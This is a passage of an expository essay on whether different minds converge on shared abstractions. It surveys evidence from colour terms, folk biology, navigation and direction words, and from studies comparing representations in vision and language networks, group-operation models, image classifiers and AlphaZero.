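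The model also relies on a scale based on human perception to measure how easily a listener could confuse two colours, so it can't show that pressure to be efficient would lead an animal with different vision, such as a bee, to the same words. Zaslavsky and colleagues used the naming data to estimate how often speakers need to refer to each colour, which makes the model's match with those data somewhat less surprising. Edward Gibson and colleagues (2017) found that languages generally convey warm colours more precisely than cool ones, and that objects in photographs tend to be warmer in colour than their backgrounds. People have more reason to talk about objects, such as ripe fruit, than about backgrounds, which could explain the difference in precision.

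Researchers can separate the influence of the eyes from other causes by studying people who have no colour words and animals that see much as people do. Alice Skelton and colleagues (2017) found that babies of four to six months divide hues into about five categories, and that some of the boundaries match the way signals from the eye are combined. The babies couldn't yet speak, which points to common biology. However, Joël Fagot and colleagues (2006) trained baboons and people to match colours and found a boundary between blue and green only in the people. Baboons have colour vision very like ours, so eyes alone don't seem to determine that boundary. Baboons may lack it because they have no language, or only because they have no reason to treat blue and green as different.

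### Names for plants and animals

Living things offer a better test of whether folk categories reflect structure in the world, because biologists can check those categories against evidence that the people who made them never had. When the ornithologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea in the 1920s, he distinguished 137 species, and the local people had 136 names for them. These people hadn't learned their categories from museums, so communication between the two traditions can't explain the match.

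Mayr and the villagers shared human eyes and ears, and perhaps an inborn habit of sorting animals into kinds, which could partly explain their agreement. Genetic comparisons avoid part of this problem. Paul Hebert and colleagues (2004) compared a short stretch of DNA in 260 species of North American birds and found that no two species had the same sequence. On average, closely related species differed about 18 times as much as members of the same species did. Taxonomists had first defined these species largely by how they look and sound, and the DNA comparison, which uses neither, also separated them. Birds of different species seldom interbreed, so differences in plumage, song, habits and genes build up together. Because so many separate signs distinguish a species, it is hard to miss and comes close to being a natural latent.

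Above the level of species, folk and scientific categories agree less. The Kalam of New Guinea group bats with most birds but leave out the cassowary, a large flightless bird. Membership in this group predicts flight well but ancestry poorly. The everyday category "tree" also doesn't match scientific groupings based on ancestry, because plants have evolved tall woody trunks many times. An oak is more closely related to a strawberry than to a pine. "Tree" is still a useful category for anyone who wants timber, shade or something to climb, and botanists use it too.

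Usefulness also affects the finer divisions. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, have few names for adult butterflies but distinguish many caterpillars, because they eat some and others damage their crops. Each caterpillar belongs to the same species as its adult, so speakers could distinguish the adults too, but they apparently have little reason to. This fits the claim that different minds use different parts of a common stock of abstractions, whereas the Kalam group for flying animals looks more like a different way of dividing up animals.

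### Finding the way

Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia track long voyages by imagining that the canoe stays still while the islands move past it. They choose a reference island off to one side, usually out of sight, and follow its direction as it shifts from the rising point of one star to that of the next. A European navigator instead marks the ship's changing position on a fixed chart.

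These methods describe the same relation. If an island lies 40 miles north of the canoe, the canoe lies 40 miles south of the island. Converting between them takes some work, because equal changes in direction don't correspond to equal distances travelled. Suppose the island is 40 miles from the canoe's course at its nearest point. As the island's direction moves from 60 to 30 degrees ahead of its direction at that point, the canoe covers about 46 miles, but over the next 30 degrees it covers only 23. A navigator who knows how far away the island is can make the conversion. The two traditions have converged on the position of the vessel by the definition that allows for translation, even though navigators in each would find the other's calculations awkward.

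Languages also differ in how they describe directions. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, might say that a cup is north of a plate where an English speaker would say it is to the left. Stephen Levinson and colleagues tested whether such habits affect memory. They showed people a row of toys on a table, had them turn around to face another table, and asked them to rebuild the row there. Dutch speakers usually kept the toys in the same order from left to right. Speakers of languages that use fixed directions usually kept the order from north to south, which reversed it from left to right.

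Peggy Li and colleagues (2011) found, however, that Tzeltal speakers, who usually describe directions as uphill or downhill, could readily use their own left and right when a task had a correct answer that required it. The first test had no correct answer, so it measured which description people preferred, not which ones they could use. Anyone who knows which way they are facing can convert between left or right and fixed directions such as north. If you are facing east, something on your left is to the north. The conversion requires knowing your heading, which quails and flies also track.

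Daniel Haun and colleagues (2006) had people and other great apes search for a hidden object. The apes and four-year-old children did better when the hiding place stayed the same relative to the surroundings than when it stayed the same relative to their own bodies. Older children and adults did better when the hiding place followed the way their language usually describes location. People seem to start with an inherited preference that communication can later override.

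### How many independent cases there are

The 110 languages in the World Color Survey provide far fewer than 110 independent tests of whether different kinds of mind converge. Their speakers have the same kind of eyes and brains and share much of their ancestors' history, and some of the languages are related or have borrowed from one another. The survey can show how much culture changes color categories when nearly everything else stays the same, but not what categories a mind with other senses would form. Lang and his co-authors likewise regard similarities between people as only weak evidence about minds in general.

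The abstractions that recur across distant lineages are mostly simple quantities that serve many tasks, such as number, direction and perhaps location. They are also the easiest for physiologists to test, since an experimenter can vary the number of dots or turn a landmark and record how a neuron responds. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a crow and a monkey both have a concept of ownership, so its absence from the list is weak evidence that they don't share it. Boundaries between colours, groupings such as "tree" and preferred ways of describing directions are known mainly from people, and they vary between cultures. Bird species are an intermediate case, because the human categories match genetic differences but there is little evidence on how other animals would divide the same birds.

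Even for the simple quantities, there are few independent origins. Crows, pigeons, titmice and quails count as one lineage in a comparison of birds with mammals, and birds and mammals may have inherited the beginnings of both their number neurons and their place cells from a common ancestor. The compass in flies and vertebrates is the most convincing case, but it is only one comparison and concerns an angle that almost any travelling animal needs.

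## Evidence from artificial neural networks

Researchers can control the development of artificial neural networks in ways they can't control the evolution of animals. They can train two networks that differ only in their data, goal or number of layers, show both the same pictures, and record every internal value. They can also compare a network trained only on text with one trained only on pictures, which separates their experience more cleanly than is possible with any two animals. However, as Stakenborg pointed out, similarities between the networks may come from the people who supplied their data.

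### Measuring agreement

A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, called a vector. The individual numbers in two networks rarely correspond, so researchers usually compare how the networks arrange the same inputs. A common measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item i, let A(i) be the k items closest to it in one network and B(i) the k closest in the other. The score is the average, over all n items, of

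|A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

It is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both networks, and about k/(n − 1) if the two arrangements are unrelated.

Suppose one network processes photographs of four animals and another processes written descriptions of them. For simplicity, each network places the animals along a line, although real networks use hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

| Animal | Position in picture network | Nearest animal | Position in text network | Nearest animal |
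|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0 | Crow | 0 | Crow |
| Crow | 2 | Bat | 1 | Robin |
| Bat | 3 | Crow | 6 | Mouse |
| Mouse | 7 | Bat | 8 | Bat |

The picture network puts the bat near the crow, perhaps because both have wings, while the text network puts it near the mouse. With k = 1, the networks give the same nearest neighbour for only the robin and the mouse, so the score is 0.5, against 0.33 by chance. With k = 2, they differ only in one of the bat's neighbours, and the score rises to 0.875, against 0.67 by chance. With k = 3, the score must be 1, because every other animal is a neighbour. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing k and n.

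Other measures use the actual distances between items. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks using the similarities between all pairs of items, so it can be low even when each item has the same nearest neighbours in both.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different goals, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows. The hypothesis is close to Wentworth's convergence claim, but concerns whole arrangements of inputs rather than particular summaries.

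Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks that differed in design, goals and training data. Networks that did well on many visual tasks arranged pictures in similar ways, while weak ones differed more. They then compared language models with vision networks, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision networks. With k = 10 nearest neighbours, the agreement score reached only 0.16, far above the chance level of 0.01 but far below the 1 that would mean perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

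They suggested three causes of convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, so training on more tasks leaves less room for differences.
- **Capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express something close to it.
- **Simplicity bias.** Networks tend to find simple ways to fit their data, and Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency is stronger in larger ones.

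The first cause resembles the result about the frog that both feeds and lays eggs. It fits one of their observations, that CLIP, a vision network that learned by matching pictures to captions, agreed less with language models after further training only on sorting pictures into fixed categories. This may be because the task was narrower, or because CLIP was no longer training on captions. The simplicity bias leads to convergence only if what counts as simple is similar across the networks, which is more likely when their designs are similar.

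Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence is certain. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur together from things that don't. In the ideal case, the similarity such a network assigns to a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

For example, suppose snow appears in 10 per cent of scenes, sledges in 2 per cent, and both in 1 per cent. They appear together five times as often as the 0.2 per cent expected by chance, which gives a similarity of 2.3 bits. A network trained on descriptions of the same scenes will learn the same similarity, provided that each scene has exactly one description and each description fits exactly one scene. Real captions don't meet this condition, because thousands of photographs fit "a dog on a beach" and writers seldom mention what readers take for granted. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof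 doesn't cover such cases, and that no photograph conveys a belief in free speech.

### Correcting the scores

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. First, measures such as CKA give higher scores when each item has more dimensions, even if the vectors are random. Second, because nobody knows in advance which layers should match, researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper networks allow more comparisons, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. Two networks of 12 layers allow 144 comparisons, while a network of 24 layers and one of 40 allow 960.

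To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that each belonged to a random picture, and redid the whole search for the best pair of layers each time. They counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all of the shuffled scores. If the real score is 0.30 and 95 per cent of the shuffled scores are below 0.25, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.07.

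Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision networks. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks, as measured by CKA, was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. With the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the arrangement as a whole.

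In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on exact distances. They added a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each network, then counts the links that the two sets share. In the four-animal example, both networks link robin to crow, crow to bat and bat to mouse, so they agree completely by this measure, even though the links have lengths 2, 1 and 4 in one network and 1, 5 and 2 in the other.

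By this measure too, all 204 pairs agreed more than chance would predict, and larger networks generally agreed more. You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. When a 10 per cent difference in length reduced a link's weight to about 39 per cent, the networks' scores fell to 35 per cent of their previous value for links and 39 per cent for neighbours. The networks seem to agree a good deal about which things are related and much less about how closely they are related. Some fall in the scores was inevitable, because the stricter rule can only lower them, so the better evidence for this is that stricter rules also weakened the tendency of larger networks to agree more.

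### Enlarging the sample

All these comparisons used the same 1,024 pictures. In a sample this small, a car's nearest neighbour in both networks may be the only other car, because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that with more cars, a vision network may match a car to one in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same model of car. Both matches are reasonable, but the two networks have then picked different neighbours.

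Koepke and colleagues kept k at 10 and enlarged the collection in which the networks could find neighbours. The score for one language model and one vision network fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still thousands of times the chance level, which also falls as the collection grows. The larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall, because pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept far more of their agreement in the same test. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1 per cent of the items, the score for language and vision stayed stable as the collection grew. With a million items, the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision networks disappeared at k = 10 and returned at 1 per cent.

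Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the agreement that Gröger and colleagues called local is fairly coarse. The networks place a car near other cars, but they differ in which cars they place closest to it.

One possible reason is that captions leave things out. Koepke and colleagues tested this with much longer descriptions, of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with length but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision networks. When they kept only the three main ways in which pictures varied within each network, the correlation between the two networks' distances was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 when they restored the finer detail. The detail wasn't noise, because it was largely the same in networks with the same kind of input. Pictures and text therefore seem to lead to different fine distinctions, even when the text describes the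 pictures at length.

Researchers still disagree about whether language models keep becoming more similar to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, and found that recent models did not continue the earlier trend on the original Wikipedia captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between performance on a broad knowledge test and agreement with vision models was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, but 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length. The correlation was similar for performance on science questions but not significant for mathematical problems, as one might expect if pictures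 and text share facts about objects more than methods of reasoning.

Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their results re-establish the trend only for coarse agreement. With good captions, their language and vision networks scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks with the same kind of input. The evidence still supports the claim that capable networks come to share broad categories across pictures and text, but it doesn't show that they are approaching a single representation.

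### Translating between networks

Herbst and colleagues found that CLIP's picture and caption vectors scored lower on shared neighbours than the vectors of some pairs of networks trained separately, even though CLIP is designed to match pictures with captions. Low scores therefore don't rule out translation between two sets of vectors, which also counts as convergence. Some researchers test for it directly.

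Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that under certain conditions a single rotation turns the vectors of one JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) into those of another. A JEPA learns from pairs of inputs that its designers have chosen as two views of the same thing. It learns to give the two inputs in each pair similar vectors, while a second rule stops it from giving every input the same vector. Suppose one JEPA is trained on pictures and another on text, and that their pairs connect the same states of the world equally often. If every input identifies its state exactly, pictures and text are just two sets of labels for those states, so both networks are solving the same problem. The rotation exists if that problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations.

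The result depends heavily on the pairs used for training. Two people's captions for the same photograph share only the scene. Two crops of the photograph also share its lighting and viewpoint, so a network trained on crops may encode these details, which no caption mentions. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, a small text network trained on well-chosen pairs scored 0.184 with a vision network on the Wikipedia sample. The best language model they tested, about 660 times larger, scored 0.154.

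The choice of pairs matters for premise 3 because when the designers decide what counts as two views of the same thing, they decide what the network should ignore. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that viewpoint is irrelevant only for matching pictures to captions, and that a system acting through a camera would have to track it. Their theorem therefore shows how shared training pressures can produce convergence, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts, but not that the world alone determines the result.

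### Human categories, data and designs

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested translation by intervening in networks. For each word, they calculated the vector that most increased a language model's tendency to produce that word when added inside the model. They did the same for the categories of 19 image classifiers that had not been trained on text. They then used some of the words to fit a rotation between the two sets of vectors, and tested it on others. If the translation works, adding the rotated vector for "elephant" to a classifier should make it more likely to label any picture an elephant.

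It worked to some extent in all 437 combinations of classifier and language model. On average, the rotated vector multiplied the odds of the intended category, relative to the others, by about 20. Measured by the logarithm of the odds, this was 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own vector. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. The rest, which was specific to the intended category, put it ahead of its close relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent by chance. Like the neighbour scores, this suggests that the networks share broad categories more than fine ones.

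The classifiers had not been trained on text, but they had learned 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of pictures labelled with categories from a database of English nouns. English had influenced them through these labels. When Murphy and Brostow examined vision networks that had learned without categories, they found no such agreement. These networks scored 0.140, below the 0.174 of comparison networks with random layers. The test is a little unfair because these networks don't produce labels, so the researchers had to add a simple classifier. The same networks do agree with language models about which pictures are neighbours, so human labels can't explain all of the agreement. Labels may explain why the agreement extends to how the networks use their representations.

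Even when networks are trained without labels, they learn mostly from pictures that people chose to take. Joséphine Raugel and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one vision network on different kinds of image, including everyday photographs and satellite images. The largest networks trained on everyday photographs most resembled human brain activity. We would expect this if the environment determines representations, but it also means that a network trained on our photographs is poor evidence about a mind with different surroundings.

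Networks might also agree because their designs are similar. All 17 vision networks in You and colleagues' main comparison were transformers, the same general design as the language models. Murphy and Brostow measured how much similar design contributes to agreement between language models. The agreement was 0.78 on a scale similar to CKA, and it fell to 0.57 when they replaced the trained layers with random ones and kept only the trained vectors for words at the output. The trained layers therefore added to the agreement, but much of it didn't depend on them.

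### Networks that learn to combine operations

Small mathematical tasks avoid most of these problems, because people don't supply any pictures or categories and researchers can work out exactly how a network gets its answers. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained networks to combine two operations of a group, such as two reorderings of a set of cards, into one. Mathematicians can represent a group by matrices that multiply in the same way as its operations combine, and most groups have several basic representations. The networks learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the training examples in the same order, and *Natural Abstractions* lists this result among the evidence against strong universality.

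The simplest case is adding hours on a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6. One network places hour a at a/7 of a turn around a circle, and another places it at 3a/7 of a turn. Both can add hours by adding angles. In the second network, for example, hours 2 and 4 are at 6/7 and 12/7 of a turn, which add up to 18/7, the position of hour 6. But the neighbours of hour 0 are 1 and 6 in the first network and 2 and 5 in the second. The two networks share no neighbours for any hour, so the neighbour score with k = 2 is 0. No rotation turns one arrangement into the other, although the hour can be read perfectly from each.

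These networks have converged under the definition that allows any translation, but a researcher using the usual measures would find no agreement at all. Chughtai and colleagues drew a similar distinction. They thought that all their networks used the same general method, but that the particular representations each one learned depended partly on chance.

Later work has disputed what the general method is. Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine reorderings of five or six objects, and explained how they work in terms of cosets, the equal parts into which a group can be divided. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed and proposed an explanation that partly unites them. They tested it by using it to prove that a network must be accurate, and for reorderings of five objects they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy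 for 45 per cent of their networks. For clock addition, Gavin McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that apparently different solutions all carry out one abstract algorithm. These papers tend to favour convergence on a method, but that conclusion depends heavily on the level of description, because almost any two correct solutions will look alike if they are described abstractly enough.

Chance can also affect what networks do in unfamiliar cases. Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, and their accuracy on ordinary test sentences differed by only about one percentage point. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where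 the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Copies that relied on word order had scored about the same on the ordinary test as copies that mostly relied on which words appeared.

### Texture and shape

Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) showed that a standard image classifier relied heavily on texture, a tendency Wentworth thought might come from a network's architecture. They used altered pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. The classifier did so 22 per cent of the time.

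The same study showed that training could change this bias. A classifier of the same design chose the shape 81 per cent of the time after training on pictures whose textures the researchers had replaced with those of random paintings. Katherine Hermann and colleagues (2020) found that training on small random crops of pictures, a common practice, encouraged reliance on texture, while adding blur, noise and colour changes reduced it. They concluded that much of the difference from people came from the data rather than the networks' internal workings. In 2023, a very large vision network chose the shape 87 per cent of the time, and a classifier that Priyank Jaini and colleagues made from an image generator reached 99 per cent.

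Tom Burgert and colleagues (2025) doubt that the original test measured the right thing, because it forces a choice between two conflicting cues. When they removed one cue at a time, they found that older classifiers depended mainly on local shapes, such as the outline of an ear, and newer designs depended on them less. Medical networks relied more on colour, and networks for satellite images relied more on texture. These results support the view that environment and task determine which features a network uses, and they weaken the case for texture bias as an example of a prior that data can't overcome.

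Closer agreement with people on such tests doesn't mean that networks use our categories. Someone who knows how a classifier works can often change its answer completely by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to prevent this by giving a classifier several versions of each picture at once, from sharp to very coarse, and combining the answers of its different layers. The classifier seemed much harder to mislead this way. Changes calculated to make it report a particular object also began to look like that object to people, which suggested that its categories had moved closer to ours.

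Jie Zhang and colleagues (2024) then showed that the method's randomness and its way of combining answers mainly hid the information that standard attacks use. Attacks adapted to the method reduced its accuracy on a test with ten kinds of object from 62 per cent to below 15 per cent. The recognisable patterns don't show that the classifier and a person would agree about unfamiliar pictures.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

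AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, so any concepts it shares with us didn't come from human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could use simple formulas to read many human chess concepts from its internal values, including which side has more valuable pieces and whether a player threatens mate. This is some of the best evidence that shared data aren't necessary for convergence. But people and AlphaZero played the same game with the same goal, so the result is weak evidence about systems whose tasks differ.

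In work first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had but people lacked. They compared the positions that followed from AlphaZero's chosen moves with those from inferior moves it had considered, and found directions in its vectors that separated the two. They kept a concept only if it appeared to be missing from human games and if another version of the network, which didn't yet use it, could learn it from examples. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new puzzles, on which all four did better.

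The study had four players and no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. It also kept only concepts that another network could learn, which removed the ones that were hardest to teach, so it doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people. It does suggest that people can learn some unfamiliar abstractions, as we would expect from Wentworth's reply about general capability. But people had studied the same game for centuries without finding these concepts. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself in hours, and that much more experience was apparently enough to lead it to abstractions that people had missed, even in an identical environment.
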